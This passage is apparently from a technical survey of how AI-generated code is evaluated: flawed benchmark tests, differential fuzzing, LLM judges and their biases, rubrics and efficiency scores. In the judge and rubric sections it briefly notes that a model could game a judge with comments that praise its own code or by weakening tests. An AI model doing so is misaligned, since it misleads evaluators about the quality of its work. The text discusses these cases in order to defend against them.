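A false failure happens when a test checks something the task left open. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one particular implementation, and in another 18.8%, they checked functionality that the description never mentioned.

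One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original developers' fix included a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name crashes the tests before they check anything. Another task comes from a change that fixed three problems with one function. The tests cover all three, although the task description includes only one.

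These are milder versions of a similarity metric's failures. A test that requires a particular function name or error message also compares the candidate with the reference solution, but only on one detail.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 difficult tasks that OpenAI audited, which makes 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. The true number is probably higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest. In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed, after looking closely at 40 that the leading systems failed.

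*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the best system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 1, 2026, so the benchmark is saturated. The score is also suspicious, because a system that failed the 82 flawed tasks and solved all the others would score about 84%. Reaching 97% requires passing at least 67 of those 82, which OpenAI calls extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described. Some unstated details are easy to guess, but models have also seen the answers. The tasks come from public code, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. On one task, the tests needed a parameter name that the description did not require, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes. OpenAI no longer reports scores on this benchmark.

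OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated pipeline with human supervision flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI puts the figure at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation. The flaws include both kinds of error. For 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem engineers chose most often was tests that check too little.

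Dan and colleagues, who maintain SWE-Bench Pro, repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89. In 141 of these, the main defect was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions never stated. In one, agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The repaired instructions state that the suffix must be removed. To check that edited instructions were sufficient, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution wrote an implementation from the text alone, which had to pass the tests.

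Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This suggests that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the failures on the old version, but the figure is somewhat inflated because one of the audits looked for flawed tasks by examining failed runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. A task whose tests wrongly rejected a patch from either model was therefore more likely to be repaired or removed than one whose tests wrongly rejected only other models' patches.

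### Measuring false failures by running code

Failing a test doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so people have to judge whether the patch was correct. Two studies from November 2026 tried to add firmer evidence.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read each task's description and tests and decide whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task when both models answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. In one flagged task, the fix must stop a date widget from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", although the issue doesn't specify a return value.

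Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests and reran them on 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, since looser tests also let more wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference between 61% and 29% is therefore better evidence of false failures than the 61% alone.

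Zhang and colleagues had models write alternative fixes for SWE-Gym tasks that followed the issue but differed from the reference in a detail the issue seemed to leave open. They counted a task as flawed if its tests rejected a fix that the model that wrote it considered reasonable. By this measure, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. Human reviewers agreed in 33 of 45 cases that the issue left the detail open. The most convincing evidence is that repairing tasks raised success by an average of 2.1 attempts out of eight, while unchanged tasks showed no gain. For one task from the Moto library, adding a sentence to the description raised a small model's success from none of eight attempts to seven.

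Flawed tests were more common in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those the small model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. False failures therefore distort comparisons between strong systems most, because flawed tasks make up a larger share of the tasks those systems fail.

### Do the two errors cancel out?

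Tests measure correctness only in part. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower the leading systems' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 14.6 percentage points on average. Accepting the patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise the scores of leading systems by 7 to 12 points, or about 9 on average, offsetting about 60% of the fall. Because the errors partly cancel, an overall score can be closer to the truth than the number of wrong verdicts suggests. But the corrections differ from system to system, and Yu and colleagues found that all 30 systems changed rank. The errors also do not cancel for someone who wants to know whether a particular patch works.

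Test writers can avoid many of these errors by writing the tests for the task instead of taking them from an old fix. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, does this. It has 113 original tasks in five programming languages, and Epoch AI describes its hand-written graders as checking observable behavior, not a specific implementation. Datacurve audited the graders of both DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro, and ProPakistani (2026) reports the error rates it found:

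| Benchmark | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

For SWE-Bench Pro, the two rates add up to 32.5%, close to OpenAI's estimate that 30% of tasks are broken, although the 32.5% is a share of verdicts, not tasks. DeepSWE's total of 1.4% deserves more caution because Datacurve was auditing its own product.

### Differential fuzzing

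When a trusted reference solution exists, a computer can generate the tests by differential fuzzing, the method Dristi and Dwyer used to label the pairs in LoCaL. The hard part is producing valid inputs, since a fuzzer normally supplies random bytes and a binary search, for example, needs a sorted list. For LoCaL, they had to set up much of this by hand. Their newer tool automates it in three steps, described in *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026).

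First, a language model reads the reference solution and at least one example input, then writes an input generator, a small program that turns random bytes into valid inputs. For a binary search, the generator builds a sorted list of distinct numbers. It then either picks the number to search for from the list or chooses one independently, so the tests cover both successful and unsuccessful searches.

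The second step checks that the generator compiles, turns 100 random byte sequences into inputs without crashing, and produces only inputs that the reference can process normally. If a check fails, the language model gets the error messages and tries again. After three failed attempts, DIFUZZI stops and reports no score.

The third step runs both programs. The fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches and uses this to steer its changes to the bytes toward parts not yet reached. This is more efficient than blind sampling when a bug lies in a branch that random inputs rarely enter. By default it stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds. If X is the set of inputs, R the reference and C the candidate, the score is

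$$\text{sim}(R,C) = \frac{|\{x\in X : R(x)\simeq C(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

Here ≃ means that the outputs are identical or that both programs fail. This is functional similarity as defined earlier, and it still depends on how the inputs are generated. If the generator almost never picked a number that was in the list, a binary search that always returned "not found" would score close to 1.

Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs from five benchmarks. Half the pairs match a reference with a one-edit mutant, and the other half match it with a program that a person or a language model wrote independently. To get the ground truth, they ran each pair on the benchmark's own tests, typically about 100 to 900 per task, and computed how often the outputs agreed. They also asked three language models to estimate the similarity from the code. The table shows each method's rank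 correlation with the ground truth, the share of non-equivalent pairs it detected, and how many of the inputs it gave as proof of a difference actually produced different outputs.

| Method | Correlation | Mutants spotted | Other non-equivalent programs spotted | Valid proofs (other programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUZZI | 0.94 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.86 | 100% | 82% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 100% | 75% | 72% |
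| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 0.63 | 95% | 51% | 11% |
| CodeScore | 0.35 | – | – | – |

CodeScore, the metric trained to predict test results from text, works only on Python, so its figure of 0.35 covers fewer pairs. On the same Python pairs, it still does far worse than DIFUZZI, with 0.31 versus 0.81 on mutants and 0.52 versus 0.90 on the other programs.

The comparison favors DIFUZZI because the ground truth is also a count of matching outputs, but on different inputs. The 0.94 therefore mainly shows that generated inputs can replace a benchmark's large test suites. The judges had to estimate from reading alone what DIFUZZI could measure, and none of the three is among the strongest current models, so 0.86 is respectable.

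A judge that called every pair different would also spot 100% of the mutants, so that column means little without a count of false alarms. When DIFUZZI reports a difference, it can show an input on which the two programs disagreed, and anyone can check the result by running both programs on that input. In 8% of the non-equivalent pairs of independently written programs, however, DIFUZZI's inputs missed a difference that the benchmark's tests had found, so even a thousand inputs chosen with some care can miss a bug.

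The method also has requirements that many real tasks don't meet. Both programs must be self-contained, and their behavior must show in a return value or printed output. DIFUZZI does not yet compare side effects, such as changes to files, which rules out much of the work in SWE-bench. The reference must also be correct. With HumanEval's faulty date checker as the reference, a correct candidate would lose points for every date on the 31st of a month. If the reference crashes on a legitimate input, the second step wrongly treats that input as invalid and has the generator rewritten to avoid it.

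### What a proof adds

A formal proof of equivalence covers every valid input, so it cannot miss a rare bug. The short argument in the first section that Candidate B is equivalent to the reference was an informal example of such a proof. Some tools automate part of this. CrossHair, for instance, uses symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for values that make two functions behave differently.

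Such proofs are rarely available for generated code. Dristi and Dwyer note that formal methods do not scale well to larger programs, and that a proof or disproof doesn't measure how similar two programs are. Liu and colleagues call formal verification the ideal but used tests instead because verification was hard even in specialized areas.

A more basic obstacle is that someone has to state precisely what to prove, and equivalence to the reference is often the wrong statement. In the date widget example, one correct fix returns "0-0-0" for an enormous year and another returns what the user typed. They are not equivalent, but both stop the crash, which is all the issue requires. Proving each of them correct would require a formal specification of which behavior matters and which is left open. Benchmarks built from issues do not include one, and writing it would mean settling the same questions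 that caused the false failures.

### Speed, clarity and fit

Even a perfect correctness test would give all correct programs the same score. Candidate B would still pass if it waited a second before each answer, or if the project already contained the same function under another name. A time limit catches only the slowest programs. Tests of ordinary behavior also don't show whether code is safe to use. Kadam found that on SusVibes, a benchmark of security-sensitive tasks from real projects, leading agents write code that works but is insecure about four times in ten.

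These qualities don't automatically improve as models get better at writing correct code. Kadam found that the more capable of thirteen current models wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code. Project maintainers also reject some patches that pass every test.

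## Can a language model judge code without a reference?

A model judge, a language model that grades code, needs neither tests nor a reference solution. Its prompt names the quality to assess, then gives the task, the candidate program and the answer format. Some prompts also include a reference solution. In pointwise judging, the model grades one candidate at a time, as right or wrong or on a scale such as 0 to 4. In pairwise judging, it compares two candidates and picks the better one. Pairwise verdicts can rank programs but can't give a pass rate, because the better of two candidates may still be wrong.

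A model can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so evaluators often run it several times and take the average or the majority. If three verdicts were independent and each was right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But a model that misreads a loop once will usually misread it again. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), repeated readability verdicts varied in only 9–15% of cases, so combining them could correct few errors. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) combines several judging strategies and reports more accurate scores than a judge using a single strategy.

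### ICE-Score and CodeJudge

*ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023), one of the first judges for code, uses a single prompt to have GPT-3.5 grade either usefulness or functional correctness from 0 to 4. A correctness score of 0 means the program would fail every possible test, and 4 means it would pass them all. The prompt contains instructions to identify what the task requires, compare the code with those requirements and assign a score, along with a warning that the length of the code can't determine whether it is correct.

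Zhuo tested ICE-Score on the same kinds of data that Zhou and colleagues had used for CodeBERTScore. On CoNaLa, ICE-Score without a reference had a Kendall correlation of 0.556 with developers' grades, compared with 0.505 for CodeBERTScore. When Zhuo compared answers to the same HumanEval problem, ICE-Score's correlation with test results was 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the best similarity metric. When Zhuo pooled all the problems, METEOR did better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.32 for ICE-Score. Adding the reference to the prompt raised ICE-Score's correlation to 0.43.

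Tong and Zhang (2024) repeated the CoNaLa comparison in *CodeJudge* and got almost the same correlations as Zhuo for BLEU, CodeBLEU and chrF, as expected for fixed formulas. But ICE-Score's correlation fell from 0.556 to 0.462 without a reference, and from 0.554 to 0.253 with one. Both studies used GPT-3.5, though possibly different versions. A published accuracy therefore applies only to one version of a model with one prompt, and may not hold after an update.

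Tong and Zhang's own judge, CodeJudge, separates analysis from grading. A first prompt has the model list the requirements, examine the logic and report any requirement the code doesn't meet. A second prompt has it turn this report into a yes-or-no verdict. Another version gives partial credit. It supplies a list of eight common error types and deducts points by severity, so an undefined function loses more points than a missed edge case.

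Tong and Zhang illustrate the difference with a function that is meant to sort the letters within each word of a sentence. The judges in this table did not see the reference.

| Candidate | BLEU | CodeBERTScore (F1) | ICE-Score (0 to 4) | CodeJudge (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks one step and crashes | 0.779 | 0.990 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Empty function | 0.010 | 0.796 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Correct, one variable renamed | 0.858 | 0.976 | 3.5 | 1 |
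| Correct, written with a loop | 0.231 | 0.800 | 3.0 | 1 |

CodeBERTScore hardly distinguishes the correct loop from a function that does nothing. ICE-Score ranks both correct programs highest but scores the empty function the same as the near miss. CodeJudge gets all four right.

It did less well on whole benchmarks. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, these were the shares of right verdicts:

| Benchmark | With reference | Without reference |
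|---|---|---|
| HumanEval in five languages | 81% | 73% |
| BigCodeBench | 75% | 55% |
| Contest problems from APPS | 68% | 57% |

Without a reference, the judge did little better than chance on the two harder benchmarks. Tong and Zhang read 600 of its wrong verdicts. In just over half, the judge misread the code's logic, and in a quarter it misinterpreted the task's requirements. In the rest, it penalized code for lacking error handling that the task did not need.

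A reference doesn't always help. On CoNaLa, including one lowered CodeJudge's correlation with developers' grades from 0.54 to 0.46. Tong and Zhang suspect that the model gave too much weight to differences between the candidate and the reference, which would be the same flaw that similarity metrics have.

### CodeJudgeBench

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 26 newer judges on harder material in *CodeJudgeBench*. They had strong models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write several solutions to each of a set of recent contest problems. They then paired a solution that passed every test with one that failed. Similar pairs for repairing code and for predicting a test's expected output brought the total to 5,352. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick the correct answer, so guessing would score 50%.

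Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average of 82%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 80%. Both can reason at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can't, scored 59%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 66%, while a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained specifically for judging scored 56%. General-purpose models are prompted to solve the problem first and then compare both candidates with their own solution. In effect, the judge writes its own reference, which can mislead it when it can't solve the problem.

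Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. Given only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 73% of its own pairs. Trouble spotting its own mistakes can't fully explain the gap, because Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy also fell, from 87% to 69%, on the same two sets. A likely cause is that every pair needs one correct and one incorrect program. This excludes problems that a model always solves, so a stronger model's pairs come mostly from hard problems. Anyone who evaluates a new model faces the same difficulty. Both the judges and the code they evaluate have surely improved since 2025.

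Swapping the order of the two candidates changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, tended to pick whichever came second. A judge with a 14-point gap must have changed its choice on at least 14% of pairs. An evaluator can find these pairs by running the judge in both orders, then count them as ties.

Jiang and colleagues also had ten of the judges grade each program separately from 1 to 5, and about half the pairs tied. QwQ-32B, for example, gave the correct program the higher grade in 46% of pairs and the lower grade in 7%, and tied on 47%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that pairwise judging works better. Its advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because QwQ would be right 69% of the time if a coin toss settled the ties, compared with 77% in pairwise judging. Ties also show where the judge rates two programs equally, which a forced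 choice hides.

### Comments, names and length

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether language-model judges change their verdicts when code is edited without changing its behavior. They collected one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each of 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages, and removed all comments. They then made six kinds of change. Four added comments, one replaced variable names with 24 random letters, and one inserted a function that the program never calls.

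The table shows how often GPT-4o accepted the Python programs as correct. The last column subtracts the second figure from the first.

| Change | Working programs accepted | Broken programs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 43.2 |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | 84.6% | 39.2% | 45.4 |
| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 79.6% | 29.0% | 50.6 |
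| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 43.0 |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 42.7 |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 44.9 |

The values in the first two columns vary a lot, while those in the last column vary much less. The changes mainly made GPT-4o more lenient or more strict, and had less effect on how well it told working code from broken code. This is still a serious problem for anyone comparing models, because a model that describes its code as correct would appear to have a higher pass rate.

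All six judges in the study had such biases, and larger models were not reliably more robust. Adding the comment "correct code" raised the share of working Python programs that LLaMA 3.1 70B accepted from 49% to 83%.

Length had a similar effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 37% of the broken Python programs in their original form and 53% after Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions. Random variable names of two or more letters also made it more lenient, and the effect grew with the length of the names. Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict reduced the average bias but lowered its accuracy on unaltered programs from 72% to 67%. The judge predicted the results of these tests without running them.

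The wording around the code can also change a judge's verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) left both candidates unchanged and added cues to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority in favor of one. Accuracy tended to rise when the cue favored the right candidate and fall when it favored the wrong one. In the worst case for a GPT-based judge, a distracting addition to the prompt lowered accuracy on test cases from 77% to 63%. One small Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs.

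These biases resemble the surface bias of similarity metrics, but they are weaker. CodeBLEU gives Candidate A, the palindrome checker with the wrong operator, a score near 1, but a judge can detect the error. The three judges that Dristi and Dwyer compared with DIFUZZI detected nearly all one-edit mutants. A judge can also accept a correct program that resembles no reference, as GPT-4o did for 85% of the unaltered working programs.

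Judges are more vulnerable than BLEU in one respect. A comment that praises the code can't raise its BLEU score, but a model trained on a judge's grades could learn that such comments raise its grade. Kadam's review of 628 studies found that optimizing a single automated quality signal invites this kind of gaming. Removing comments before judging is a simple defense. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the judges' average accuracy by only about one point, much less than the shifts in the table.

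### Readability

Running the code can show that a judge was wrong about correctness. Its readability ratings can only be checked against programmers' opinions, which often differ. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) puts the typical correlation between one rater and the average of all raters at about 0.5. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the ratings in existing datasets contradict themselves.

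In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) built the CoReEval benchmark from 656 pieces of Java, Python and CUDA code that developers had rated. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and six small models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Telling the models which aspects developers care about, such as nesting and code length, brought their ratings of test code closer to the human ratings but made them more variable.

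Using a stronger model has not solved the problem. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol the best simple prompt from Ouédraogo and colleagues and averaged three verdicts per program. Over six datasets, the model's average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.54, about the same as the 0.53 for an older formula that uses three simple measurements of the code.

An average correlation of 0.54 is respectable if a single human rater manages about 0.5, but the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.76. The lowest came from a dataset that averages 121 people's ratings of each snippet. Noisy ratings can't explain that result, especially since the older formula reached 0.75 on the same data. People gave one snippet an average of 2.6 out of 5, while GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20 despite listing its unexplained arguments, a one-letter name and an overlong line.

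The same model was much better at noticing when a program got worse. Wang and Barr degraded production code in 13 ways, for example by deleting comments or replacing names with unrelated ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.5% of the altered Java files and 92.7% of the altered Python files lower than the originals. Wang and Barr point out that these changes are easy to spot, but the results still suggest using a judge to compare two versions of the same code rather than to rank unrelated programs on one scale.

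### Judging by rubric

An overall grade doesn't show which faults the judge counted or how heavily. A rubric makes this explicit by listing criteria for the judge to mark one at a time. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a separate rubric for each task in SWE-bench Verified. The agent first explored the repository, reading the code around the bug and the places that call it, then wrote criteria under four headings: whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch meets the description, whether it avoids cheating (such as weakening a test), and whether it should run properly.

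Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ of 1, 2 or 3, from nice to have to essential. GPT-5 then read each patch without running it and marked each criterion as met (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = 0). The patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If a patch meets criteria with weights of 3 and 1 but misses one with a weight of 2, it scores 4/6, or 0.67.

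To test the rubrics, Raghavendra and colleagues had two Qwen models write 16 patches for each of the 500 tasks. Each method then chose one patch per task. The next table shows how often the chosen patches passed the benchmark's own tests, which only the perfect choice had access to.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
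| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| One overall grade from GPT-5 | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric achieved 56–63% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while GPT-5's overall grade achieved 41–50%. Rubrics also beat tests written by the same agent, partly because those tests had to run in the repository and separate good patches from bad ones. This doesn't show that rubrics are better than carefully written tests, which were the standard here.

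When a patch passed the benchmark's tests but the rubric scored it below 0.7, 54% of the rubric's objections were useful, identifying problems such as a missed edge case or a fix that left the root cause in place. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or at odds with the task. GPT-5 both scored the patches and classified the objections, so human reviewers need to confirm the 54% figure. Even the original developers' patches lost points, mostly because some criteria required the edit to be in a particular place, the same fault as a test that requires a particular function name.

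### When to use a judge, and how to calibrate it

If good tests exist, they should determine correctness. A model judge is useful when the code can't run or nobody has written tests, and for qualities that tests don't cover. It can also check another automatic measure. Kadam found that repeatedly revising code to satisfy a static analyzer reduced the number of reported issues, but a model judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested.

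Calibration means running the judge on programs whose correctness is already known, and measuring the share t of working programs it accepts and the share f of broken programs it accepts. If it then accepts a share a of new programs, one can estimate the share that really work:

$$\text{estimated pass rate} = \frac{a - f}{t - f}$$

On Moon and colleagues' unaltered Python programs, GPT-4o accepts 84.7% of the correct ones (t = 0.847) and 36.9% of the incorrect ones (f = 0.369). If half of a new batch works, the judge accepts 60.8% of it, and the formula correctly estimates that 50% works. If every program in that batch also carries the comment "correct code", the judge accepts 70.6%, and the formula estimates that 70.5% works, although the true share is still 50%.

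The correction therefore works only if the new programs resemble the calibration sample in style as well as difficulty. It also corrects only the average and doesn't identify which accepted programs are broken. An evaluator comparing two models should calibrate the judge separately on code from each, and recalibrate whenever the judge or its prompt changes.

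## How can the efficiency of generated code be scored?

Two correct programs for the same task can differ in speed by a factor of thousands, sometimes because of a few characters. These three functions all check whether a list of numbers contains a repeat.

```python
# Reference solution
def has_duplicate(items):
    seen = set()
    for x in items:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
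    return False

# Candidate C
def has_duplicate(items):
    seen = []
    for x in items:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.append(x)
    return False

# Candidate D
def has_duplicate(items):
    return len(set(items)) < len(items)
```

Candidate C stores the numbers it has seen in a list, so Python compares each new number with all the earlier ones, and the running time grows with the square of the input's length. The reference and Candidate D use a set, where a lookup takes about the same time regardless of the set's size, so their running time is proportional to the input's length. Although C is slower, its BLEU score against the reference is 0.76, compared with 0.18 for D.

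Similarity to a reference solution is an especially poor measure of efficiency when the reference is slow, because a faster algorithm usually looks different and so loses points.

### Scoring a speedup by its resemblance to another

*NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) scored some efficiency improvements by similarity. Its benchmark includes 98 changes that developers made to Android apps so that they would respond faster or use less memory, bandwidth or energy. A model gets the original file and has to improve it in the same respect. DiffBLEU then measures how closely the model's edits resemble the developers'. GPT-4's best score for response time was 35.9 out of 100. This could mean that it made few of the apps faster, or that it made many of them faster but with different changes from the developers'.

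Singhal and colleagues used DiffBLEU because the apps run on different devices and operating systems, which makes them hard to time. To support this choice, they report that DiffBLEU scores correlated across models at 0.98 with test results on a bug-fixing task, 0.91 with a static analyzer's verdicts on maintainability and 0.72 with its verdicts on security. None of these comparisons involves speed. They suggest that the correlation for security is lower because a vulnerability can have several good fixes. A slow program can also have several good fixes, so the same problem could affect efficiency scores.

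Singhal and colleagues did measure running time, averaged over 25 runs, for another set of tasks in which a model speeds up a Python program. With its best prompt, GPT-4 made these programs 2.4 times as fast on average, compared with 3.7 times for the known fast versions. An edit that broke the program or slowed it down counted as no change.

### Small inputs hide slow programs

Running the code helps only if the inputs are demanding enough. Suppose that each comparison or lookup takes ten nanoseconds and that the list contains no repeats. The duplicate checkers then take this long:

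| Length of list | Candidate C (quadratic) | Reference (linear) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| 1,000 | 5 milliseconds | 0.01 milliseconds |
| 100,000 | 50 seconds | 1 millisecond |
| 1,000,000 | 83 minutes | 10 milliseconds |

Two programs can both pass a correctness test on a small input with no noticeable difference in running time, even if one is far slower on larger inputs. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a recursive program for computing Fibonacci numbers with one that uses a loop. They are about equally fast for the third number, but for the fortieth the gap is around a millionfold.

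Large inputs do not always reveal slow code. If a list of a million numbers starts with the same number twice, C stops almost immediately. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* that a program that tests whether a number is prime takes long only on large primes. It finishes quickly on most large numbers, because half of them are even. Yang and colleagues' tool automatically looks for inputs that make a program slow. A language model compares a fast run with a slow one and writes a condition that describes what caused the slowness, such as a sorting routine receiving a list in reverse order. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that meet the condition.

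### From running times to scores

Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *EffiBench*, use the simplest measure, a ratio. They took 1,000 problems from the programming site LeetCode, along with a highly rated human solution to each, and computed

$$\text{normalized time} = \frac{T_{\text{candidate}}}{T_{\text{reference}}}\qquad\qquad \text{normalized memory} = \frac{M_{\text{candidate}}}{M_{\text{reference}}}$$

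A value of 1 means the candidate is as efficient as the reference, and higher values mean it is less efficient. Only programs that pass all the tests are scored. On average, GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long to run as the human solutions.

Because failed programs are excluded from the averages, a weak model that solves only easy problems can look efficient. StarCoder2-15B had the best average time of all 42 models, at 2.59, but it solved only 0.7% of the problems. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared seven stronger models on the 210 problems that all seven solved. Their average times ranged from 3.05 to 3.27, and their memory averages were all 1.90.

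Seven models wrote almost equally inefficient code, and GPT-4's slowest solution to any of the 210 problems took 4.04 times as long as the reference, hardly more than its average of 3.06. A fixed delay that affected only the generated programs, such as loading an extra library, would explain this pattern better than the cause Huang and colleagues suspect, which is that optimal solutions are rare in the models' training data. If so, we can infer little about the models' choice of algorithms from the threefold average slowdown.

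Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, compare each candidate with many human solutions, on average 18.4 past LeetCode submissions per task. Their measure, Beyond, gives a correct program with running time t the score

$$\text{Beyond} = \frac{t_{\max} - t}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}$$

where the two limits are the slowest and fastest human times. Programs outside this range get 0 or 1, and incorrect programs get 0. Leading models of the time passed 65% of the tasks but scored below 50% on Beyond.

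Du and colleagues describe this score as a percentile, but the formula doesn't count how many solutions the candidate beats. Suppose five human solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,000 milliseconds. A candidate that takes 140 milliseconds beats only one of them, but its score is 860/900, or 0.96. One very slow submission can therefore give a high score to a candidate that is slower than most of the human solutions.

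A program that exceeds its time limit causes another difficulty. If an evaluator stops Candidate C after 20 milliseconds and records that as its running time, a run that needed 50 seconds looks 2,500 times faster than it was. The benchmark ENAMEL, which Qiu, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (2024), avoids this by giving no credit at or beyond the limit. Small inputs first check correctness. The candidate then runs on several levels of increasingly large inputs, and its score at level l is

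$$f_l = \frac{\max(0,\ T - t_l)}{T - t_l^*}$$

Here T is the time limit, t is the longest time the candidate takes on any test at that level, and t* is the longest time an expert's reference solution takes. A program that times out at one level gets zero for that level and all higher ones. The program's score e is a weighted average over the levels.

Suppose the three levels use lists of 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 numbers and count equally, and the time limit is 20 milliseconds, twice the reference's longest time. C takes 5 milliseconds at the first level, so it scores 15/19.99, or 0.75, there. It times out at the second level, so its overall score is 0.25, compared with 1 for the reference.

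To score a model, Qiu and colleagues extend pass@k to eff@k, the expected efficiency score of the best of k sampled programs. With n samples sorted from lowest to highest score, the estimate is

$$\text{eff@}k = \sum_{r=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{r-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, e_{(r)}$$

The fraction is the chance that the r-th lowest score is the highest among k random picks. If a model writes one wrong program, one like C and one like the reference, the scores are 0, 0.25 and 1. Its eff@1 is the average, 0.42, and its eff@2 is 0.25/3 + 2/3, or 0.75. Its pass@1 is 0.67 and its pass@2 is 1.

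GPT-4 had an eff@1 of 0.454 and a pass@1 of 0.831. Qiu and colleagues correctly conclude that models fall well short of expert code, but HumanEval's own human-written solutions do too, with an eff@1 of 0.455. The average efficiency of the correct programs alone (eff@1 divided by pass@1) is 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for HumanEval's solutions. Some of the expert's advantage comes from tricks that few programmers would think of. In one task, counting uppercase vowels at even positions, half the models' programs were correct but the average efficiency score was only 0.03, because the expert used an obscure built-in text function.

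Liu and colleagues take their references from other models instead. For their benchmark EvalPerf, they collected correct solutions by 21 models, ran them on demanding inputs, and sorted the solutions to each task into groups of similar cost. They kept 121 tasks with at least four such groups. The slowest solution in each group serves as a reference, and the Differential Performance Score (DPS) is

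$$\text{DPS} = \max\left(\{0\} \cup \{\,r_i : c_i > c\,\}\right)$$

where c is the candidate's cost, c with subscript i is the cost of reference i, and r with subscript i is the share of collected solutions in that group or a slower one. Suppose the groups, from slowest to fastest, contain 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the solutions. A candidate that beats the second reference but not the third scores 70%. A model's overall score is the average over the tasks it solves.

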